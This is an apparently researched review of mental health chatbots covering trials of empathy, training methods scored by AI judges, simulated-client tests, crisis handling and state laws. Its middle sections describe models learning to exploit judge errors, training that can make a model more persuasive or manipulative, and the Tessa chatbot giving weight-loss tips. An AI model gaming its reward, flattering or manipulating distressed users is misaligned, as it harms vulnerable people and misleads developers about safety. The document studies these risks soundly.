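*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot by the company Spring Health, in which 125 adults with at least mild symptoms were paid to use a prototype for two weeks. After their first conversation, participants rated it on seven qualities. Three of these ratings correlated with greater improvement: feeling that the chatbot understood their concerns and needs (0.22), finding it professional (0.25), and finding its replies personalised (0.29). Feeling heard and validated was not significantly linked to improvement.

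This fits the idea that accurate, specific replies help people more than warm ones do. It also casts more doubt on alliance scores. When participants answered similar questions a week later, feeling heard and validated had the strongest link with the alliance. A chatbot might therefore get a high alliance score through validation that does little for symptoms. However, the pilot had no control group, and the correlations are too imprecise to establish that understanding matters more than validation.

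Huang and colleagues compared whole trials with one another. Two reviewers read the published descriptions of each chatbot and rated its emotional responsiveness, meaning how well it adapted its empathy to the user. The more responsive chatbots reduced depression by 0.63 standard deviations and the less responsive ones by 0.42, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference in completion was clearer. People using the more responsive chatbots had about three times the odds of completing the trial compared with the control groups, while the less responsive chatbots had no significant effect on completion.

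Empathy may therefore help mainly by keeping people in treatment. This conclusion is tentative because the reviewers never saw the conversations and the trials differed in many other ways.

A stronger test would vary only empathy. Huang and colleagues cite a Chinese trial of a chatbot called XiaoE as evidence that greater emotional awareness led to better outcomes. But the statistical test they quote appears to be a simple comparison of the trial's three groups, so it may show only that the groups differed, not why.

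*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a pilot that came closer. Researchers assigned Afghan women to GPT-4, to a chatbot that acted as a supportive listener, or to a waitlist, and those who chatted rated the chatbot's empathy. The two chatbots may have differed in more than empathy. Each group had only about 20 women, and those who chatted did so for only an hour, so the pilot could detect only a large and rapid effect.

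### Two explanations for the modest benefits

One explanation is that people improve mostly because of the exercises, the constant availability and putting their troubles into words, so relational empathy matters little for mild problems. The man whose mother is moving in might sleep better once he has written down what he will say to his wife, even if the chatbot misread his first message.

If the exercises produce most of the benefit, a scripted chatbot should help about as much as a generative one that uses the same exercises, and better attunement should make people like a chatbot more without improving their symptoms much. The evidence partly supports this. In its first trial, the scripted chatbot Woebot had an effect size of 0.44 for depression, close to what Kuta and colleagues found for generative chatbots. Participants in several studies also praised the chatbots for being available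 and not judging them.

It is less clear whether the exercises help. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, people who used ChatGPT with no set exercises did as well as those who used the therapy chatbot, so having somewhere to talk may matter more than following a method. In the Spring Health pilot, the amount of use was not significantly linked to improvement, but everyone was paid to use the chatbot for about the same time, which would make such a link hard to detect.

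The other explanation is that attunement matters most for people these trials exclude, and over longer periods than the trials cover. The Swedish trial excluded people with severe depression or a substantial risk of suicide. Ash's researchers excluded people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, and Spring Health excluded anyone who had recently thought about suicide or self-harm. Participants often received reminders, and the treatments lasted two to eight weeks, which leaves little time for a relationship to become strained and recover.

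On this view, attunement would probably matter more when problems are more severe and conversations continue for months. Chatbots would probably also do worse without screening and supervision, especially with people who find it hard to trust others or to say when something is wrong.

The trials contain a few hints of this. In the Swedish trial, participants with ADHD or autism finished with more social anxiety than others who had started at the same level. Hlynsson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots need to adapt better to such users. Of the 45 participants who answered a questionnaire about negative effects, 31 (69%) attributed at least one to the treatment, most often the return of unpleasant memories. Painful memories can also surface in good therapy, where a therapist can notice and slow down. Some participants also complained that the chatbot forgot what they had told it. One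 found it overwhelming that the app kept responding no matter what, and wanted limits on use.

Other results fit this view less well. In the Spring Health pilot, people with more severe symptoms improved more. That is weak evidence, because unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement even without treatment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a semester-long randomised trial of an app called Flourish, is more informative because it had a control group. Loneliness fell faster among those given the app, and the app's effects did not differ significantly with how well people were at the start. But the app is meant to prevent problems, so the trial probably included few people in crisis.

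Each explanation could be correct for different people. The first explains the results so far better, but almost all of those results come from people and periods for which the second also predicts that attunement will matter least.

### Compared with no care

Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist is a poor way to find out why the chatbot helps, but a waitlist resembles the situation of many chatbot users. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries, receive treatment that meets minimum standards. Waiting times average more than three months. Dartmouth estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

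For someone who would otherwise get no help, an advantage of a quarter to half a standard deviation in depression is worth having, even if a good therapist would do more. These systems may also reach people who would not see a therapist even if more were available, since some avoid treatment because they want to deal with problems themselves or feel too busy. The case is weaker for anxiety, where several trials found no significant benefit.

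The comparison with no care has limits because people who use a chatbot at home lack the supervision Therabot's users had. Even Kuta and colleagues' ChatGPT group differed from ordinary users, because the researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, told participants how often to chat and reminded them twice a week.

The benefit also depends on the chatbot not replacing other care the user could have had, and a trial of a few weeks is too short to show whether it does.

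## Training, human backup, professional standards and law

The safety of a person who talks to a chatbot alone depends on how the developer trained and tested the model, what the product does in a crisis, and which rules bind the company. Most of these protections rest more on argument than on evidence from real clients.

### Training for several goals at once

A model trained only to sound empathic may become less careful about safety. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training for several goals together. They first surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. Respondents rated empathy, active listening, trust, respect for autonomy and support for self-motivated change as important, and 62.7% ranked empathy highest. The researchers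 used these five qualities as training goals and added safety as a sixth.

They turned 150 of the survey responses into personas and used 100 of these in training, which had four steps:

1. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts from people seeking help.
2. GPT-5, playing 50 of the personas for each post, ranked the five replies on each goal.
3. A separate reward model for each goal learned to predict these rankings.
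4. Training made the better reply in each pair more likely, by an amount that depended on all the goals together.

With two equally weighted goals, the last step favours the reply with the higher combined score:

Combined score = 0.5 × empathy score + 0.5 × safety score

Suppose a man writes that he has stopped taking his antidepressants and feels wonderful. A reply that congratulates him scores 4 for empathy and 1 for safety, an average of 2.5. A reply that welcomes his good mood but asks whether his doctor knows scores 3 for empathy and 4 for safety, an average of 3.5. Training on both scores, rather than on empathy alone, would therefore favour the second reply.

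The table shows how often each model won when GPT-5, playing 50 other personas, compared its replies with those of the other models.

| Training | Empathy comparisons won | Safety comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety together | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Two separately trained models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitation of empathic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

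These figures show a trade-off between the two goals, but they are relative, so 47.8% does not mean that half of a model's replies were dangerous. Adding more goals also weakened the gain in safety. A model trained on all six won 52.3% of its safety comparisons and the untrained model won 46.8%, but the difference was not significant.

Beikzadeh and colleagues write that their method prevents a model from pleasing patients at the expense of safety. It cannot guarantee this because it uses a weighted sum, so a high enough empathy score can outweigh a poor safety score. They also trained and tested the model on single replies, so they did not teach it to notice a mistake and adjust.

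### Training on simulated users

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, by Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), comes closer to training attunement. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Here it practises on a simulated user, and the scoring guide changes at every turn:

1. The simulated user sends a message.
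2. A second model reads the conversation and writes a scoring guide for the next reply. The guide divides the weight between understanding the user's view, validating their feelings and helping them move forward.
3. The model in training writes six possible replies.
4. A third model scores each reply against the guide.
5. Training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
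6. The conversation continues, for eight turns in all.

An invented example about the man whose mother is moving in shows the effect of the changing weights. A sympathetic reply scores 0.5 for understanding, 0.9 for feelings and 0.2 for moving forward. A practical reply scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 on the same measures.

| His message | Weights for understanding, feelings and moving forward | Sympathetic reply | Practical reply |
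|---|---|---|---|
| "I've hardly slept since." | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| "Just tell me how to break it to my wife." | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The method therefore addresses both early advice and endless validation. On SentientBench, a test with simulated users, a small model trained this way scored 91.4 out of 100. It scored 64.2 when the three weights were always equal and 41.6 when the criteria were the same at every turn. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology compared its replies with those of two models trained by earlier methods, without knowing which was which. They chose the new model's reply 51.5% of the time and each of the others about 24%.

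This is encouraging, but these people judged individual replies and were not seeking help themselves. Huang, Han and colleagues also warn that such training can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

### How a model learns to please its judge

In both methods, the score comes from another model, not from a person who feels better. If the judge makes a consistent mistake, training rewards it. For example, a judge that rewards naming a feeling, whether or not the client has it, would make wrong guesses such as "You must be heartbroken" more common. A simulated user that calms down whenever it reads kind words creates the same problem. Self-critique may not fix this, because the rewriting step in the *MATE* studies made replies more agreeable.

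Beikzadeh and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. GPT-5 supplied the rankings for training and also judged the outcome. It rated the model trained on six goals above the untrained one on practically every question. Six licensed clinicians then compared the two models' replies to 100 of the questions, without knowing which was which. Most of them favoured the trained model on 64 questions and the untrained one on 27, and they were evenly split on nine. The training apparently improved the replies, but by much less than GPT-5's ratings imply. The clinicians' judgments are a rough standard too, because their agreement about which reply was better overall was barely above chance.

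The gains in Huang, Han and colleagues' study also depended on which model was the judge. On EMPA, which scores whole simulated conversations, the trained model beat the untrained one by 80 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 68 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. Another DeepSeek model had scored the replies during training, which may explain part of the difference. The new method still ranked above the older ones with all three judges.

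More accurate software for judging replies would help in training counselling models. *Measuring What Matters!! Assessing Therapeutic Principles in Mental-Health Conversation* (Mazhar, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared software's ratings of 10,172 remarks by therapists with experts' ratings, on principles such as warmth and respect for autonomy. The model Qwen3 scored 38.6 out of 100 for accuracy (F1), and a system built on the same model that also received examples and explanations scored 63.3. Even the better judge made many mistakes that a model in training could learn to exploit, so developers should test the trained model with different judges and with people.

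### CARE-Bench and the limits of simulated clients

Developers can also look for failures before release by having a model counsel simulated clients. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make such clients realistic in *CARE-Bench*, a Chinese-language test. It is unrelated to CAREBench, the child safety test.

The researchers began with more than 1,500 published counselling cases. GPT-4o extracted each client's history, family, personality and current concerns, and two psychologists corrected the results. The researchers then selected 500 profiles, ranging from primary school pupils to people near the end of life, and balanced them across eight topics.

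Ten psychologists talked to the clients simulated by the model Qwen2.5-Max and wrote rules wherever the behaviour seemed unrealistic. Clients have about five rules each on average. One emotionally unstable and disagreeable client stubbornly rejects suggestions at first, then reveals helplessness. Before the client sends a message, the software turns the rules into yes-or-no questions, checks the message against those that apply and rewrites it if it breaks a rule.

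Finally, GPT-4o scores the whole conversation on three scales designed for human counsellors, which measure therapeutic alliance, empathic understanding (using a scale by Barrett-Lennard) and counselling skills.

| Model | Alliance (1 to 5) | Empathy (−3 to +3) | Skills (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeChat | 3.26 | 1.44 | 3.45 |
| CPsyCounX | 3.51 | 1.68 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.51 | 1.63 | 3.72 |
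| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.59 | 1.70 | 3.78 |
| GPT-4o | 3.62 | 1.59 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.96 | 2.10 | 4.39 |

MeChat and CPsyCounX, both built for counselling, had the two lowest scores for skills, so specialised training does not guarantee a better counsellor. All six models are now old, so the pattern of faults is more useful than the ranking. On the alliance scale, the models scored highest on the bond and lowest on agreeing on tasks. They rarely pointed out a client's contradictions and usually kept the conversation harmonious instead.

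The models did worse with clients who had little self-discipline or were emotionally unstable, with children under 12, and with male clients. When clients with little self-discipline expressed hesitation and futility, the models pushed them towards tasks too early and lost their trust. The models repeatedly suggested that emotionally unstable clients calm down.

Two psychology professionals tested 50 of the simulated clients by talking to each for at least ten turns. With the rules, the clients scored 6.25 out of 7 for authenticity but only 4.08 for how much they challenged the counsellor. A model could do well with such clients and still fail with a real one who argues, lies or stops replying. Simulated clients also have no life between sessions, so the simulation can't show whether advice would go wrong in practice.

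Wang and colleagues found fairly good agreement between GPT-4o's scores and those of two psychologists (0.72). This supports the scoring, but only a comparison with real clients could show that the best model in the simulation is also the best for them. Until then, passing a test with a simulated client is only weak evidence that a model is safe, though failing is a good reason to delay its release.

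Some failures appear only after release, so developers need to keep monitoring their systems. Harris (2025) describes how the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after Tessa gave users tips on losing weight.

### Crisis detection, handover and session limits

Software that detects danger will raise many false alarms, because most users are not in crisis. OpenAI estimates that about 150 in every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 users, a detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only 12% of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, 57% of its alarms would be right.

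How a chatbot responds to signs of suicide risk matters as much as how accurately it detects them. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only asks, "Are you thinking about ending your life?", but it can do much more if the company calls the police or tells a parent. A sensible design would ask first and involve other people as the danger becomes clearer.

Some users describe feeling abandoned when a chatbot gives them a phone number and stops. A live handover could prevent this. The chatbot would keep talking until a trained person joined, and would pass on what the user had agreed to share. None of the studies cited here tested such a handover, and staffing it would be hard. If staff intervened as often as Therabot's did, a million similar users would need about 33,000 interventions a week.

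Session limits address dependence and the mistakes that build up in long conversations. If 3% of replies contain a harmful mistake, shortening a conversation from 20 replies to 10 cuts the chance of at least one from 46% to 26%. However, users can start again or switch to another product, and a sudden cut-off could feel like rejection. None of the studies covered here tested whether session limits help.

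Developers have introduced some of these measures. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks and parental controls that can alert parents to signs of acute distress. In October 2025, it said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that an update had reduced ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, measured by the company against its own standards. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

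Independent tests support part of OpenAI's claim. GPT-5.5 was far better at recognising a crisis than at avoiding harmful replies in Liao and colleagues' simulations, so developers seem to have improved crisis detection more than how the model handles the rest of the conversation.

### Clinical supervision and professional guidance

Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest that models could draft replies for therapists to review. A therapist who knows the client could catch a wrong guess about the client's feelings before the client saw it. But review takes time, and the clinicians in that study often disagreed about which of two replies was safer, so with a single reviewer, which replies reached clients would depend on who reviewed them.

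A therapist can also ask about the chatbot a client already uses. If the man whose mother is moving in tells his therapist that a chatbot blamed his sister, they can discuss that conclusion. The American Psychological Association (APA) has published guidance on raising the subject, *Discussing AI use in therapy*. Evidence for deliberately combining a chatbot with human sessions is still limited, since the Romanian pilot with students had no control group.

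The APA is much more cautious about chatbots used in place of a professional. Its advisory says generative AI should not be used for psychotherapy, diagnosis or crisis support, according to *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* by Wysa, which sells a mental health chatbot. According to Social Work Today's *AI, Wellness Apps Alone Cannot Solve Mental Health Crisis*, the stated reason is that these tools lack the scientific evidence and regulation needed to keep users safe.

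The APA's own survey gives a more mixed picture. In April 2026, 1,242 American psychologists answered it, and 77% said that patients had used AI for support or a related purpose. The medical information service epocrates reports what clinicians with such patients had seen:

| What clinicians reported about these patients | Share of clinicians |
|---|---|
| Felt supported or validated | 68% |
| Used a chatbot to reinforce healthy coping skills | 41% |
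| Developed a dependency on a chatbot | 36% |
| Showed distorted thinking or delusions | 15% |

These percentages are shares of clinicians, so the last row does not mean 15% of patients had delusions. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The patients had a psychologist to notice problems, unlike many people who use chatbots for support.

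### American state laws

The United States has no federal law on AI therapy. Moen (2026), in *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. Another 12 laws, in 11 states, cover companion chatbots. The table shows the law in five states as of December 2026.

| State | Status | Main rules | Enforcement |
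|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | In force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | In force since July 2025 | An AI system may not claim to be a therapist, and companies may not offer one specifically programmed to provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
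| Utah | In force since May 2025 | Mental health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell what users type or use it to target adverts | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California | Companion chatbot law in force; further law for minors signed in September 2026; AI therapy bill vetoed | Disclosure and crisis rules; the newer law adds time limits for minors, safety plans and alerts to parents | Companies may be legally liable for failing to act |
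| New York | Companion chatbot law in force; stricter law for minors starts on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure and crisis referral; the newer law bans 12 kinds of unsafe feature for under-18s | Under the newer law, the attorney general can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down |

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* treats empathy as part of a professional's work. It defines therapeutic communication to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting. Licensed professionals may not let AI communicate with clients in this way, or use AI to "detect emotions or mental states".

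The Act would therefore probably stop an Illinois therapist from giving clients a supportive chatbot to use between sessions. It might also prohibit software that estimates from a transcript how a client feels about the alliance. A later Illinois bill proposed a limited research exemption, on the grounds that studies with proper safeguards need not weaken consumer protection.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 903 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). An early draft, the California State Senate's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, shared the Illinois law's title and purpose. The bill would have banned companies from advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

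Newsom signed a law named after Adam Raine, which OpenAI supported. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert could save a life, but the possibility of one could also discourage teenagers from telling the chatbot anything, especially if they are afraid of a parent. False alarms would make that more likely.

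The New York law for minors, signed on 28 October 2026, deals more directly with the relationship between user and chatbot. Among other things, it bars chatbots from pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies must also check users' ages.

Disclosure rules are easy to comply with but do little about poor attunement, because someone who knows that a chatbot is software can still accept what it says about their sister. California's first companion chatbot law requires disclosure only where a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Crisis rules may also have limited effect if a company can comply by putting a phone number at the end of a long reply.

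### Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union

American regulators can act without a new law. In December 2024, the APA complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In a letter quoted by Harris, the APA objected that chatbots used for support needed neither clearance from the Food and Drug Administration nor any evidence that they were safe and effective. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. States also use consumer protection law, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

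In Britain and the European Union, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. A company that claims its therapy chatbot treats depression must therefore show that the chatbot is safe and performs as claimed. A general-purpose chatbot can have the same conversation without meeting that requirement, because its maker does not present it as a treatment. The EU's AI Act applies more widely. It requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and it bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

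### Whether bans push people to general-purpose chatbots

Critics of bans on AI therapy argue that people in distress will instead use general-purpose chatbots with fewer safeguards. The wording of the Illinois and Nevada laws supports their argument. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and Nevada's ban covers systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care. People in either state can still confide in ChatGPT, but a clinic may be unable to offer a supervised chatbot such as Therabot.

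The claim about safeguards is weaker. Moore and colleagues found that publicly available therapy chatbots often responded inappropriately, and the therapy chatbot in Kuta and colleagues' trial worked no better than ordinary ChatGPT. Losing access to a poor therapy chatbot might therefore do someone little harm. The studies covered here also did not measure whether people changed products after a ban, and many people were already using general-purpose chatbots.

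The objection is also much weaker against a narrower rule, such as Tennessee's ban on advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Such a rule addresses the documented danger of products like Character.AI's "Therapist" persona. It does not prevent a clinic from offering a supervised chatbot that it describes honestly.

Utah permits mental health chatbots under certain conditions, which also leaves room for supervised use. A company there gains some legal protection if it files a safety policy. This arrangement would benefit users more if the policy had to include tests of whole conversations and a plan for reaching a person in a crisis. On present evidence, such conditions are easier to defend than a ban that covers supervised systems but not general-purpose chatbots.
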